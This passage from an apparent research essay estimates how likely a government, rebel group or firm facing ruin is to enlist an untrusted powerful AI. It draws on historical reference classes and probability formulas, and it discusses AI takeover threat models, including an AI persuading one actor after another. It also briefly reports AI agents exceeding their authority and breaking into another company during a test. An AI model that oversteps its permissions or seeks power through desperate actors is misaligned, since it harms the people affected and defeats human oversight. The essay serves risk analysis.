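Such protection is worth less if the government is about to fall, since its successor can cancel it. Hardware is a better offer, but poor states and most rebels have little of it, while failing cloud companies have plenty. The objection is therefore a good reason to keep the share for rebels low, but a weaker reason to discount governments and firms that would choose a system themselves.

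### AI in the wars of 2025 and 2026

Armies already let AI control weapons, most visibly in Ukraine. Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* (2026) summarises a New York Times investigation of a Russian strike on the city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. Operators sent about six drones towards a petrol station and had no radio link to them afterwards. The software on one drone chose what to hit, probably propane tanks, but the drone missed and struck an apartment building, killing three people. Two of the drones contained a small Nvidia computer that sells from $249, so sanctions had not kept this kind of hardware from Russia.

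The strike comes close to enlistment in some respects. No human approved the final target, and the error killed civilians. Salon's *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones* (2026) describes the strike as limited autonomy, because people had chosen the petrol station as the target area. It also describes another Russian drone, the V2U, which can select and attack targets without an operator after launch.

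Neither drone meets the definition, because Russia's leaders are not facing ruin. The software is also far from a capable general-purpose system, since it compares camera images with the kinds of object it has learned to recognise. If such software counted, the next losing army with a few autonomous drones would settle the question, and we would not learn whether desperate leaders will trust an AI with broader power.

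Ukraine's government faced ruin in early 2022, but no longer did by the time AI guidance became common. In September 2026, its defence ministry said that successful AI-guided strikes had increased tenfold since the start of the year and that a human decides when to use the technology, according to Hindustan Times. Normally an operator picks the target and the software steers the last part of the flight, even if jamming cuts the radio link.

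Some Ukrainian systems are a little more autonomous. Kempkey and colleagues cite a 2025 Wall Street Journal report that groups of Ukrainian drones coordinate attacks with limited human oversight. During Ukraine's raid on Russian air bases in June 2025, some drones that lost their signal used AI to continue along a planned route, and their warheads armed automatically when they detected a target, according to Dnes.bg's *Украинските дронове вече сами довеждат атаката до край след загуба на сигнал* (2026).

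Ukrainians disagree about how soon people will give up more control to AI. *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026) reports President Volodymyr Zelenskyy's warning that AI could lead battlefield decisions as early as 2027. An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* (2026) expects operators to remain necessary in the medium term. He points out that a drone flying 200 kilometres alone could make an error and threaten friendly troops or civilians, which gives even a desperate army a practical reason to hesitate.

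Armed groups are further behind. The Syrian rebels who overthrew Assad reportedly received about 150 drones and 20 experienced operators from Ukraine, but Kempkey and colleagues note that this aid played only a modest role and transferred human skill rather than AI. They also cite a 2025 review that found that terrorists' use of generative AI was "largely ad hoc and experimental".

No public case from 2025 or 2026 meets the full definition. A general-purpose model in charge of an army would almost certainly count as untrusted today, because even OpenAI's own agents exceeded their authority during a test in July 2026 and broke into another AI company, Hugging Face.

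### From 75 actors to about 13

Each filter applies to the actors that passed the one before. The shares are judgements, with the low and high values in brackets.

| | Distinct actors per decade, middle case | Access | Time | Means | Left after all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governments | 30 | 80% (40–95%) | 40% (20–70%) | 80% (60–95%) | 7.7 |
| Rebel groups | 22 | 50% (10–80%) | 60% (40–80%) | 20% (10–40%) | 1.3 |
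| Firms | 15 | 90% (70–100%) | 80% (60–90%) | 33% (25–50%) | 3.6 |

The middle value of N is about 13 actors, most of them governments. The time filter removes more governments than the other two filters combined. Only about one of the 22 rebel group entries remains after filtering, so even a large error in the number of defeated rebels would barely change the total.

Using every low value leaves one exposed actor, and using every high value leaves 108. Either total would be right only if every judgement were wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel. The usual way to combine them is to express each low or high value as a ratio to the middle one, take logarithms, add their squares and take the square root. Doing this for each kind of actor and adding the results gives a range of about 3 to 50, which is a better guide to N than 1 to 108.

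| Actors per decade | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the three counts | 20 | 75 | 248 |
| After removing duplicates | 17 | 67 | 228 |
| Could get a capable AI | 7 | 49 | 209 |
| Would also have time to use it | 3 | 27 | 164 |
| Would also have the means | 1 | 13 | 108 |
| **N, if the errors are independent** | **3** | **13** | **50** |

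## How likely one of them is to take the risk

By the middle count, about 13 actors per decade could enlist a powerful AI while facing ruin. How many would do so depends on p, the probability that any one of them takes the risk. We can't measure p directly, because capable AI has been available to desperate leaders for little or no time. The usual substitute is a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to supply a starting frequency. We can examine leaders losing wars, governments that turned to atrocities or poison gas, governments that invited dangerous foreign helpers, and peoples who allied with foreign conquerors. For each kind of case, we need the number of desperate actors who took the risk, divided by the number who could have.

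### Leaders who are losing wars

A leader who expects prison or death after even a mild defeat has little reason to accept one. In *Fighting for Survival*, Goemans (2000) compared three fates after a war: keeping power, losing it, and losing it and being exiled, imprisoned or killed. Only the leaders of "mixed" regimes, in which several groups compete for power but much of the population is excluded, were likely to suffer the worst fate whether they lost moderately or disastrously. Such leaders tend to fight on, and their wars last longer and kill more soldiers on both sides.

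Goemans argues that democracies and dictatorships should get out of losing wars sooner than mixed regimes, democracies to appease the public and dictatorships to keep internal enemies from overthrowing them. This doesn't imply a low p for the juntas and strongmen who make up much of N, because N counts only actors facing ruin, which excludes dictators who expect to survive a modest defeat. The dictators it includes expect the worst fate, so they have the same incentive to take risks as the leaders of mixed regimes.

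Other researchers look at the individual leader instead of the regime. *The Decider's Dilemma* (Croco 2011) calls leaders "culpable" if they were in charge when the war began, or if they took over midway and were politically connected to a culpable predecessor. Culpable leaders face punishment at home if they lose, and *Peace at What Price?* (Croco 2015) uses this to explain why some leaders stay in wars they are unlikely to win. Culpable leaders also achieve better outcomes than others on average, so fighting on is not always foolish.

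*Leader Incentives and the Termination of Civil War* (Prorok, 2013) has the most useful numbers because it covers rebels too. Prorok took a random sample of civil wars fought between 1980 and 2010 and identified 479 leaders, 286 of governments and 193 of rebel groups, in 120 episodes of fighting. When neither side had a culpable leader, a war had a 14.3% chance of ending in a given year. The chance was 7.3% with one and 4.8% with two. If those rates stayed constant, 46% of wars without culpable leaders would last more than another five years, compared with 78% of wars with two.

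Culpable leaders also conceded less. Among 207 leaders in office when their wars ended, a culpable leader had a 15% chance of conceding a central issue, compared with 61% for other leaders, with other conditions held equal. The true gap could be from 22 to 65 percentage points. Prorok (2015) later found a similar effect in *Leader Incentives and Civil War Outcomes*, with culpable leaders 69% less likely to make concessions. They were also between 65% and 96% more likely than other leaders to be punished for doing badly in the war.

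These rates include leaders who were winning and had no reason to concede, so they can't be used directly as the rate for desperate leaders. Prorok's outcome scores allow a closer estimate. Of 212 leaders in office when their war ended, 90 lost something, and 26 of those 90 (29%) led their side to total military defeat. The other 64 stopped fighting before that point.

The figure of 26 out of 90 is a misleading estimate of p for two reasons. Some of the 26 may have wanted to surrender but had no offer to accept. More importantly, a leader who fights on keeps command of an army he already understands, whereas one who enlists an AI gives up some of that command. The figure is some evidence of how many leaders will risk everything to avoid defeat, but not of whether they would do so by enlisting an AI.

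Whether a group takes the risk can also depend heavily on one person. Jonas Savimbi, who led the UNITA rebels in Angola, kept refusing to settle as his chances shrank. Government soldiers killed him in February 2002, and about six weeks later his successors signed a peace agreement. UNITA's military position was equally desperate before and after his death, so someone who knew only that would have made the same forecast for him and for his successors.

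### Killing civilians and using poison gas

Besides fighting on, which is a fairly passive gamble, states under pressure have adopted methods they would normally reject. Downes (2006), in *Desperate Times, Desperate Measures*, analysed wars between states from 1816 to 2003 and found two conditions that help explain why governments deliberately attack civilians. One is a plan to annex the enemy's territory. The other is desperation in a long war of attrition, when a government wants both to win and to lose fewer of its own soldiers. Downes illustrates the second with Britain's blockade of Germany in the First World War, which was meant to starve the population.

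Downes's dataset could be used to calculate the share of states in wars of attrition that targeted civilians. Duck of Minerva's *Tallying Collateral Damage* (2009) describes it as covering 100 wars and recording separately whether each government targeted civilians. But even an exact share would be a poor guide to p. Downes's "desperation" includes many governments that could have lost the war and survived, such as Britain in 1915, which was anxious but not ruined. The victims were also foreigners, and a government that starves an enemy city takes little risk of losing control of its own army.

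The work is more useful for showing that brutal regimes are not the only ones that target civilians. Downes (2007), in *Restraint or Propellant?*, found that democracies kill more civilians in wars of attrition than in other wars, and that in wars of attrition they kill about as many as autocracies do, or perhaps more. In *Targeting Civilians in War*, Downes attributes the restraint of the American-led campaigns against Iraq in 1991 and 2003 to quick victories over much weaker enemies, which let democracies win without abandoning their principles.

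Danger can also affect decisions at lower levels of command. In Italy between 1943 and 1945, the Germans and their Italian allies were fighting the Allied armies and partisans at once. Costalli, Moro and Ruggeri, in *The Logic of Vulnerability and Civilian Victimization*, link the killing of civilians there to periods when the front was moving. They explain the link by unreliable supplies and by commanders knowing less about what was happening around them. An army in that position would also have the most use for an AI system that could gather reports and direct supplies.

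Poison gas is a closer comparison, because it is forbidden and a losing government either has it or doesn't. There is no standard list of governments that held chemical weapons while facing ruin. These are nine of the best-known cases, and historians could dispute several of them.

| Government | Threat | Used gas against it? |
|---|---|---|
| France, 1940 | German invasion | No |
| Soviet Union, 1941 | German invasion | No |
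| Italy, 1943 | Allied invasion | No |
| Germany, 1945 | Allied invasion | No |
| Japan, 1945 | American advance | No |
| Iraq, 1982–1988 | Iranian offensives | Yes |
| Iraq, March 1991 | Uprisings after the Gulf War | Yes |
| Libya, 2011 | Rebels and NATO air strikes | No |
| Syria, 2012–2015 | Rebel advance | Yes |

Three of the nine governments used gas, or 33%. (The United States has accused Sudan's army of using chemical weapons in 2024, which the army denies.) But the rate differed sharply between the Second World War and the later cases. The five governments that refrained during the war all faced enemies who could reply with gas. Japan had used gas for years in China, whose army could not. In the four later cases, the people on the ground had little or no gas to reply with, and three of the four governments used gas. The exception, Libya, kept most of its mustard gas in bulk containers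 that its army could not fire.

So fear of retaliation seems to have restrained these governments more than horror at the weapon did. A government thinking of enlisting an AI would face no similar deterrent unless foreign powers threatened to bomb its servers, and the lack of one would suggest a rate nearer to three in four. But gas has no aims of its own, so Assad could use chlorine without risking control of his air force. The comparison is therefore only weak evidence that cornered leaders will share power, though it is good evidence that they will break rules.

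### Inviting a dangerous helper

A government that invites foreign troops or mercenaries to save it shares power with them. They bring their own weapons and goals, and the government may be unable to make them leave. Again there is no standard list of such cases, so those below are well-known ones in which a government in serious danger let foreign forces in.

| Host and helper | Who ruled the host afterwards |
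|---|---|
| Angola, Cuban troops, 1975 | The host government |
| Lebanon, Syrian army, 1976 | Syria dominated politics until 2005 |
| Ethiopia, Cuban troops, 1977 | The host government |
| Afghanistan, Soviet army, 1979 | Soviet forces killed the president and installed another |
| Angola, Executive Outcomes (a South African mercenary company), 1993 | The host government |
| Sierra Leone, Executive Outcomes, 1995 | The host government |
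| Yemen, Saudi-led coalition, 2015 | The president gave up power in 2022, reportedly under Saudi pressure |
| Syria, Russian air force, 2015 | The host government |
| Libya, Turkish forces, 2020 | The host government |
| Central African Republic, Russian and Rwandan forces, 2020 | The president, though the Russian mercenary company Wagner guarded him and ran mines |

The helper gained control in three of the ten cases, or four if Wagner's position counts. That share is probably higher than the true rate, because dramatic betrayals are easier to remember than cases like Wagner's failed mission to Mozambique in 2019, which ended after a few months and changed very little.

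Afghanistan's communist leaders made the worst of these bargains. They repeatedly asked Moscow for troops during 1979, as rebellion spread and their army fell apart. President Hafizullah Amin was still hoping for more Soviet help when Soviet special forces stormed his palace that December and killed him.

Rulers have known what happened to Amin for more than 40 years and have still invited foreign armies. Mali and the Central African Republic kept their Russian contractors even after Wagner's fighters marched towards Moscow in June 2023, against the government that had armed them. Niger's junta brought in Russian personnel the following year. By then the Russian defence ministry was taking over Wagner's work in Africa, so the hosts may have thought the mercenaries were under control.

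To turn this into a frequency, we also need to count the endangered governments that invited no one. Between 2016 and 2025, Libya and the Central African Republic are clear cases of endangered governments that did invite someone. Mali in 2021 and Niger in 2024 are doubtful cases, because neither junta was plainly about to fall. Two to four invitations among about 30 endangered governments is 7% to 13%. But p covers only actors that could have enlisted help in time, and only about 12 of the 30 would have had a month's warning. Two to four out of 12 is 17% to 33%.

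A government that stops paying mercenaries can expect most of them to leave eventually, whereas an AI that has copied itself onto other machines may not leave at all. Executive Outcomes left Sierra Leone in early 1997, after the government agreed to send it home, and its soldiers had homes and families to return to. Foreign soldiers also have a government behind them whose interests are fairly easy to guess. A cautious ruler should therefore prefer them to an AI. But he may not have the choice, since few foreign governments will risk soldiers for a ruler who is about to fall, while anybody can download a model. A model is also far cheaper than the Russian mercenary group Wagner, which reportedly charged Mali about $10 million a month.

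### The allies of the conquistadors

Daniel Kokotajlo's *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020) gives a fuller version of Shulman's remark about the conquistadors' local allies. It uses three conquests of the early sixteenth century to argue that a small force with moderately better technology and cunning can sometimes take over a much larger society. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men. Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168. Afonso de Albuquerque, who usually had around a thousand Portuguese soldiers, seized key ports around the Indian Ocean within about seven years.

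All three relied on local people who had quarrels of their own. Pizarro allied with some of the Inca generals after killing their emperor. At the final assault on the Aztec capital, in May 1521, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors. The warriors' leaders are the relevant actors for estimating p, because they helped a force they did not understand to defeat a familiar enemy.

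The most important of them were the Tlaxcalans, whose city-state had held out against the Aztec empire for decades. The archaeologist David Carballo explains in *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press) that they fought the Spaniards at two places in September 1519 before offering them an alliance, food and shelter, and tens of thousands of soldiers. By then they had seen what horses and steel could do. An AI would give a government a similar demonstration if it offered benefits the government could check immediately.

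The Tlaxcalans misjudged what kind of ally they had. In central Mexico a victorious city normally taxed the losers and left their politics, religion and trade alone, but Spain was beginning to rule directly. The leaders who chose the alliance had judged the newcomers by the only empires they knew. Tlaxcala did benefit from helping, since it campaigned for and kept a degree of self-government for the rest of the century. But the Spaniards took control of the whole region and, by Kokotajlo's account, broke the treaties they had signed. A government that thinks of an AI as a clever mercenary might misjudge its ally in the same way.

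Tlaxcala had successfully resisted the Aztecs for a long time, so its leaders may not have expected to fall. If they didn't, they made their alliance out of ambition rather than desperation, and the case shouldn't be in the numerator.

Readers of Kokotajlo's essay raised a different objection, that smallpox and other diseases, not the Spaniards' skill, defeated the Aztecs and the Incas. He replied that disease played no part in Afonso's success, and that even a society that had lost 90% of its strength would have been vastly stronger than the invaders. The dispute hardly matters for the Tlaxcalans' alliance with the Spaniards, which they made before smallpox reached the Aztecs in 1520.

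Selection bias is a more serious problem. Kokotajlo denies that he picked convenient cases. He points out that three such conquests came from one small region within a few decades, and that he had predicted a third would exist before he found Afonso. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, an audience member asked about failed conquistadors, and Kokotajlo guessed that six to twelve expeditions had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved, and that some attempts on India had probably failed too. This is a fair answer to the question of whether the conquests were luck.

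The Spanish conquests show how sensible leaders can talk themselves into a dangerous alliance, but they don't help estimate p, the chance that any one actor takes the risk. A few hundred men could conquer an empire only if local people joined them, so a list of successful conquests includes only places where somebody agreed to help. To estimate how often rulers agreed, we would have to count every ruler who met such an expedition. That would include failures such as Juan Ponce de León's 1521 expedition to Florida, which isn't cited as a precedent for takeover because the Calusa attacked his colonists and fatally wounded him. Refusal was common even in Mexico, the most famous success, where many cities stayed loyal to the Aztecs, some tried to remain neutral, and others joined Cortés and later abandoned him.

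### What a record of no cases shows

No publicly known actor facing ruin has yet enlisted an untrusted AI. It is tempting to treat this as evidence that p is close to zero, and there is a simple way to check how strong the evidence is. Suppose n actors could have enlisted an AI, each had the same chance p of doing so, and they decided independently. The probability that none did is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

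(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The shortcut works well when n is more than about 30, and the table gives exact values.

| Exposed actors who all declined | 95% upper bound on p |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 13 | 21% |
| 50 | 6% |
| 300 | 1% |

So 50 refusals would rule out only values of p above about 6%. The middle N of 13 per decade is 1.3 actors a year, so even if we generously treat the models of early 2025 as capable, there have been only about two exposed actors since. Their refusals are compatible with almost any p. At the same pace, it would take nearly 40 years without a single case to bring the bound down to 6%.

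The count n includes only actors who could have turned to an AI, so it excludes the hundreds of governments that fell before 2025, none of which had that choice. Their record is only indirect evidence about p, through what they did with the dangerous help that was available to them.

Secrecy and shared reasons for refusing also weaken the evidence from even a long clean record. If outsiders notice only half of all enlistments, a record of 50 apparent refusals gives an upper bound of about 12%, twice what it would be if they noticed every one. If 50 governments all declined because the models of the time were poor at military planning, their refusals reflect the limits of those models, and the next government to face ruin may have a better one.

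### Reasons for a lower or a higher figure

Distrust is the most obvious reason an actor facing ruin might not enlist an AI. Rulers who fear coups are careful about who commands armed men, and many keep their forces divided so that no single general can overthrow them. Handing an army to a machine seems to go against the caution that has helped keep them in power. Failures in battle would strengthen their distrust if, as Kempkey and colleagues argue, such failures make commanders warier.

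But the same fear could also make a ruler more willing to use an AI. A president who suspects his generals may find an AI attractive because the people he would otherwise rely on are the ones he fears, and the AI has no clan, no rank and no friends in the army. About half of the governments in the middle count are in danger from their own soldiers or other insiders.

Subordinates can refuse to take part in a leader's gamble. In October 1918, with Germany's defeat certain, its admirals ordered the fleet out for a last battle with the British. Sailors on several ships disobeyed, and the mutiny grew into the revolution that ended the monarchy. In 1997 Papua New Guinea's government hired the mercenary company Sandline to fight rebels on the island of Bougainville. The head of the army had the mercenaries arrested and sent home, and the prime minister stepped aside.

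Using an AI takes the cooperation of fewer people than sending out a fleet, which can't sail without its sailors. A few technicians could connect a model to existing drones, and the rest of the army might not know until the drones flew. Subordinates also aren't always more careful than their leaders. Chae argues in *Military Capacity and State-perpetrated Killings during Internal Conflicts* that military weakness reduces control over soldiers and makes them more desperate. A surrounded colonel might widen a model's permissions without asking superiors in the capital.

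Exile offers a safer way out, and *Regime Type, the Fate of Leaders, and War* (Debs and Goemans, 2010) argues that leaders make concessions more readily when losing office would harm them less. But exile has become less available to some leaders. *Should I Stay or Should I Go?* (Krcmaric, 2018) found that rulers who had presided over atrocities used to go into exile about as often as other rulers, but are now about six times less likely to. *Leaders, Exile, and the Dilemmas of International Justice* (Political Violence at a Glance, 2018) dates the change to 1998, when governments agreed to create the International Criminal Court and British police arrested Chile's former dictator Augusto Pinochet.

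The same article lists Assad among the rulers who preferred to cling to power. Six years later he fled to Moscow, beyond the court's reach. Of the five rulers since 2016 who fell to something other than a coup, three (Assad, Ghani and Hasina) escaped abroad. Exile is still available to a ruler who has a friendly country to go to and a way to get there. But he can often wait until the last day to leave, so the option of exile may not stop him from trying an AI first. In the earlier example, a ruler had to give up a comfortable exile to gamble. If he can gamble and still flee afterwards, the option of exile makes the gamble safer for him.

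Persuasion would raise p. Shulman's imagined AI argues, promises and threatens, but a human salesman could equally do the persuading. A company that sells military software has a strong incentive to tell a frightened minister that its product is reliable, and the minister has no time for independent tests.

Ignorance of the danger may raise p more than anything else. The people in the reference classes all knew they were doing something dangerous. Bethmann Hollweg knew that submarines might bring in the United States, and Assad knew what sarin does. A government that regards an AI as ordinary software won't think it is gambling. It might let a model plan supply routes in March, send orders to depots in April and direct artillery in May, when there are no longer enough officers to check its work. Each step is small and saves lives or time, so the government could end up enlisting an untrusted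 AI without anyone having decided to take that risk.

### A range for p

The evidence fits most naturally into a product of two chances:

p = g × a

g is the chance that an exposed actor takes a drastic risk to save itself, and a is the chance that the risk includes giving an untrusted AI real power. Like N, both are conditional on a capable AI existing.

Historical cases give some guidance on g. In these cases, 29% of losing civil-war leaders fought on to total defeat, 33% of endangered governments with poison gas used it, and 17% to 33% of endangered governments with enough warning invited foreign forces. These figures agree partly by luck, since two of them come from short lists of famous cases. Still, 30% is a reasonable middle value, with 10% and 50% as the extremes.

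There is no data for *a*. An AI would compete with offensives, foreign troops, mass conscription and other remedies that leaders understand better. But leaders can try several remedies at once, and an AI is cheap and quick to obtain. The middle value of 25% is based on the assumption that one in four leaders who were ready for a drastic step would enlist an untrusted AI.

| | g | a | p |
|---|---|---|---|
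| Low | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Middle | 30% | 25% | about 8% |
| High | 50% | 60% | 30% |

In the low case, leaders see a powerful AI much as governments in the Second World War saw poison gas, as something that could easily make their own position worse. In the high case, armies and ministries already use AI agents everywhere by the time danger comes, and letting them act alone seems a minor change. At the middle figure, about one exposed actor in 13 enlists an untrusted AI.

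The errors in g and a probably aren't independent, because anyone who overestimates how reckless cornered leaders are will set both numbers too high. The full range from 1% to 30% is therefore safer. If the errors were independent, the method that narrowed N would shrink the range to about 2% to 20%.

The same range has to cover all three kinds of actor, although most of the evidence is about governments and rebels. It is probably too high for firms, because their managers usually lose less if they fail, and because p for firms should include only the added probability that comes from desperation.

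Nearly all of this is judgement. The historical cases might let us estimate g to within a factor of two or three, but the value of a is a guess about behaviour that nobody has observed. Patel doubts that any government would be so stupid, which amounts to giving a a very low value. If he set a at 2% and accepted everything else, p would be 0.6%, and no evidence available today could show that he was wrong.

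## Combining the numbers into one probability

If Patel is right and p is only 0.6%, any one government facing ruin is very unlikely to enlist an untrusted AI. But if 13 actors decided independently, the chance that at least one of them did so would be 7.5%. At the middle p of about 8% (7.5% before rounding), that chance would be 64%.

To get these totals, multiply the actors' separate chances of refusing, each 1 − p. The chance that nobody enlists an AI is then (1 − p)^N, and in every other case at least one does, so

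aggregate probability = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, used the same formula to estimate how long a civilisation would last if many people had the means to destroy it. The paper also derives a useful approximation. When p is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is almost exactly −p. Even at p = 10% it is −0.105. Since (1 − p)^N is the same as e raised to the power N × ln(1 − p),

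aggregate probability ≈ 1 − e^(−Np)

Np is the average number of enlistments to expect in the period, and for small p the total depends on almost nothing else.

| N | p | Np | Aggregate probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 20 | 1% | 0.2 | 18% |
| 13 | 7.5% | 0.98 | 64% |
| 100 | 1% | 1 | 63% |

The total is nearly equal to Np when Np is small, but falls further below it as Np grows, because a decade with several enlistments counts only once. With 13 actors at 7.5% each, there is a 36% chance of no enlistments, a 38% chance of exactly one and a 25% chance of more.

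Solving the formula for an even chance gives p = 1 − 0.5^(1/N), or roughly 0.69/N. That is 0.7% for 100 actors, 3.4% for 20 and 5.2% for 13. Someone who accepts that 13 actors will be exposed but thinks the event is unlikely must therefore believe that p is below about 5% or that the actors don't decide independently.

### Actors who differ

A general who expects to be shot is probably more willing to take the risk than a chief executive who expects to look for another job. If we know each actor's own p, we can find the chance that all of them refuse by multiplying their separate chances of refusing. Suppose three of the 13 actors have a p of 25% and the other ten have 2.25%. The average is still 7.5%, but the chance that at least one enlists an untrusted AI rises from 64% to 66%.

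Differences between actors raise the total because numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal. For example, 0.9 × 0.9 is 0.81, but 0.8 × 1 is 0.80. Spreading p unevenly therefore lowers the chance that everyone refuses. The effect is usually small, but it can be large if one actor is almost sure to act. If one actor's p is 100%, the total is 100% regardless of the others.

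*On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (Sotos, 2021) gives a shortcut for actors with different values of p. An actor with three times the usual p counts as three ordinary actors, as long as no actor's p is above about 10%. A junta at 9% in a group of governments at 3% would add three to N.

The same paper describes a ceiling effect, in which a new danger adds little when the total probability is already high. If p is 7.5%, ten more actors raise the total from 21% to 64% when N is 3, but only from 98% to 99% when N is 50.

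### A shared p that nobody knows

Not knowing p lowers the total probability, which is the opposite of the effect of known differences between actors. Suppose there are 100 actors, and p is equally likely to be 0.01% for all of them or 2% for all of them. The total is 1% in the first case and 87% in the second, which averages to 44%. Averaging the two values of p before using the formula would instead give 64%.

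The second method goes wrong because the total rises quickly at first and then levels off as p increases. Raising p from 1% to 2% adds 23 percentage points, but lowering it from 1% to almost zero subtracts more than 60. So the possibility that p is very low lowers the total more than the possibility that p is high raises it.

Lenders have a similar problem when they estimate how many borrowers will default together. Doria, Luciano and Semeraro (2022), in *Machine Learning in the default prediction of credit portfolios*, model credit-card holders who share an unknown chance of default, Q. Once we know Q, each borrower's default tells us nothing about the others. Applied to exposed actors, the model gives

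aggregate probability = 1 − average of (1 − Q)^N

where the average covers all the possible values of Q, weighted by how likely they are. Doria and colleagues let Q follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two parameters, a and b. Its mean is a/(a + b). With this curve, the chance that nobody acts is

b/(a + b) × (b + 1)/(a + b + 1) × … × (b + N − 1)/(a + b + N − 1)

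If a is 0.1 and b is 9.9, the mean is 1%, but the true value is more likely than not to be below 0.01%. The probability that at least one of 100 actors enlists an untrusted AI is then 22%, about a third of the 63% that the simple formula gives.

In this example, the correlation between any two actors' choices is only 9%, yet it lowers the combined probability by about two-thirds. A correlation that small is hard to detect even with good data, and there is no data on who enlists AI.

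Knowing the correlation wouldn't be enough to determine the total either. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that p is 10% for everyone, and otherwise it is zero. The mean is still 1% and the correlation still 9%, but the total for 100 actors falls to 10%. The exact shape of the curve matters a lot here because the chance that no actor enlists an AI depends heavily on how likely p is to be close to zero. Doria and colleagues treat the shape as less important than the mean and the correlation, which is reasonable for a lender, who worries about unusually many defaults.

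Spread in P around the same average makes survival less likely if it describes differences between people, some of whom are more dangerous than others. If it describes doubt about a single value that applies to everyone, it makes survival more likely. These two kinds of spread are easy to confuse. In a paper on civilisations, Sotos states that any spread makes survival less likely, which is true only in the first case.

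*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) uses a similar argument to explain why we might see no sign of other civilisations. In its toy example, several factors, each estimated at 0.1, multiply to a one-in-a-billion chance that a given star has a civilisation. Our galaxy has enough stars that, at those odds, it should contain some civilisations. If each factor could instead be anything from 0 to 0.2, an empty galaxy becomes quite plausible, because a few very low values are enough to make life rare everywhere.

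### Whether a suitable AI exists

The most important shared cause is whether a suitable AI exists. If none exists, p is zero for every actor, so the aggregate probability can't be higher than the chance that one exists.

Kempkey and colleagues warn that their analysis may count some routes to disaster more than once, because the spread of AI capabilities drives them all. We could make the same mistake here by treating a junta's access to AI and a rebel group's access as independent events, when one published model could give both access.

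AI agents can already carry out long hacking tasks, but there is no public evidence that any model can save a government. A reasonable judgement is a 50% chance that a capable system is available from about the start of 2027, a 40% chance that the first arrives around the start of 2031, and a 10% chance that none arrives before 2037. If the first arrives in 2031, about 60% of the exposed actors remain, or 7.8 of the 13. With p at 7.5%, the total probabilities in the three cases are 64%, 46% and zero, and their weighted average is 50%.

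If there is a 10% chance that no suitable AI exists, the total probability of an enlistment can't exceed 90%. This limit matters most when the number of actors (N) or each actor's chance of enlisting an AI (p) is high. For example, with 50 actors at 30% each, the simple formula puts the probability at almost 100%.

### When actors influence one another

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes failures that spread from one system to another from failures that happen together because of a common cause. Actors' choices can also spread, because leaders watch what happens to other leaders.

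Imitation can change the number of enlistments but not the probability of at least one, because an actor can copy an enlistment only after one has happened. If five governments copy a junta that saved itself with an AI, there are six enlistments instead of one. If the AI betrays the junta and frightens everyone else away, there has still been one enlistment.

The p in the formula should therefore be the chance that an actor enlists an AI when nobody is known to have done so before. Some of the evidence used to estimate p comes from governments that hired Russian mercenaries when they could see that others already had. Some of these governments might not have wanted to be first, so the middle estimate of p may be a little too high.

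Dependence between actors can change the total greatly even if each one's p stays the same. The total must lie between the largest single p and Np. For 13 actors at 7.5%, it could be as low as 7.5%, if they all always made the same choice, or as high as 97.5%, if no two ever enlisted an AI in the same decade.

Actors' choices are more likely to move together than apart, and that lowers the total. Li (2026), in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, proves a general version of this for AI systems that work in several steps. If errors at different steps tend to occur together, the chance of at least one error is no higher than it would be with independent errors. (For a system with backups, which fails only if every part fails, the same tendency is harmful.)

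*Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) gives a simple way to model partial dependence. The paper is about AI agents that make the same mistakes because developers built them on the same model. With probability ρ the agents all behave alike, and otherwise they behave independently. For exposed actors, this gives

aggregate probability = ρp + (1 − ρ) × [1 − (1 − p)^N]

If ρ is 30%, the total for 13 actors at 7.5% falls from 64% to 47%.

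Crises also come in clusters. A financial crash can ruin many data-centre companies at once, and a regional war can threaten several governments. Suppose a calm decade has 3 exposed actors and a bad one has 23, and the two are equally likely. The average is still 13, but the combined probability falls to 52%, because the ten extra actors in the bad decade raise it by less than the ten missing from the calm decade lower it. *Robust Bernoulli Mixture Models for Credit Portfolio Risk* (2024) has a related result for lenders, whose losses vary more widely when defaults depend more strongly on a common factor.

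Clustering can also make each actor more desperate. A foreign power that would rescue one ally may be unable to rescue five. If p doubled to 15% in the bad decade, the total would rise again, from 52% to 59%.

An AI that approaches one actor after another, as in Shulman's scenario, could learn from each refusal. Suppose it has a 2% chance of persuading the first actor. If it never improves, it has a 23% chance of persuading at least one of 13 actors. If it gains one percentage point after every refusal, its chance with the last actor is 14%, and its chance of persuading at least one rises to 67%. But governments could warn one another about the offers, so the AI's chances might fall with each attempt instead.

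Unlike imitation, the fear that a rival will accept first can take effect before anybody has enlisted an AI, because a rumour is enough to cause it. If four of the 13 actors had this fear, and it doubled their p to 15%, the combined probability would rise from 64% to 74%. Four may be too many, though, because the enemy of an actor facing ruin is usually winning and has less need for desperate measures.

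### The unilateralist's curse

The formula is also central to a well-known argument about mistakes by well-meaning people. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider a group in which any member can take an action that affects everybody. Each member wants to act only if the action would be good for everyone, but may misjudge its value. The larger the group, the more likely it is that somebody overestimates the benefits and goes ahead. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, who released about one or two dozen rabbits in Australia in 1859 because he thought they could do little harm.

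In this model, each member sees the action's true value plus a random error. If the true value is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, each member has a 16% chance of thinking the value is positive. With only four members, the chance that somebody acts is about one half.

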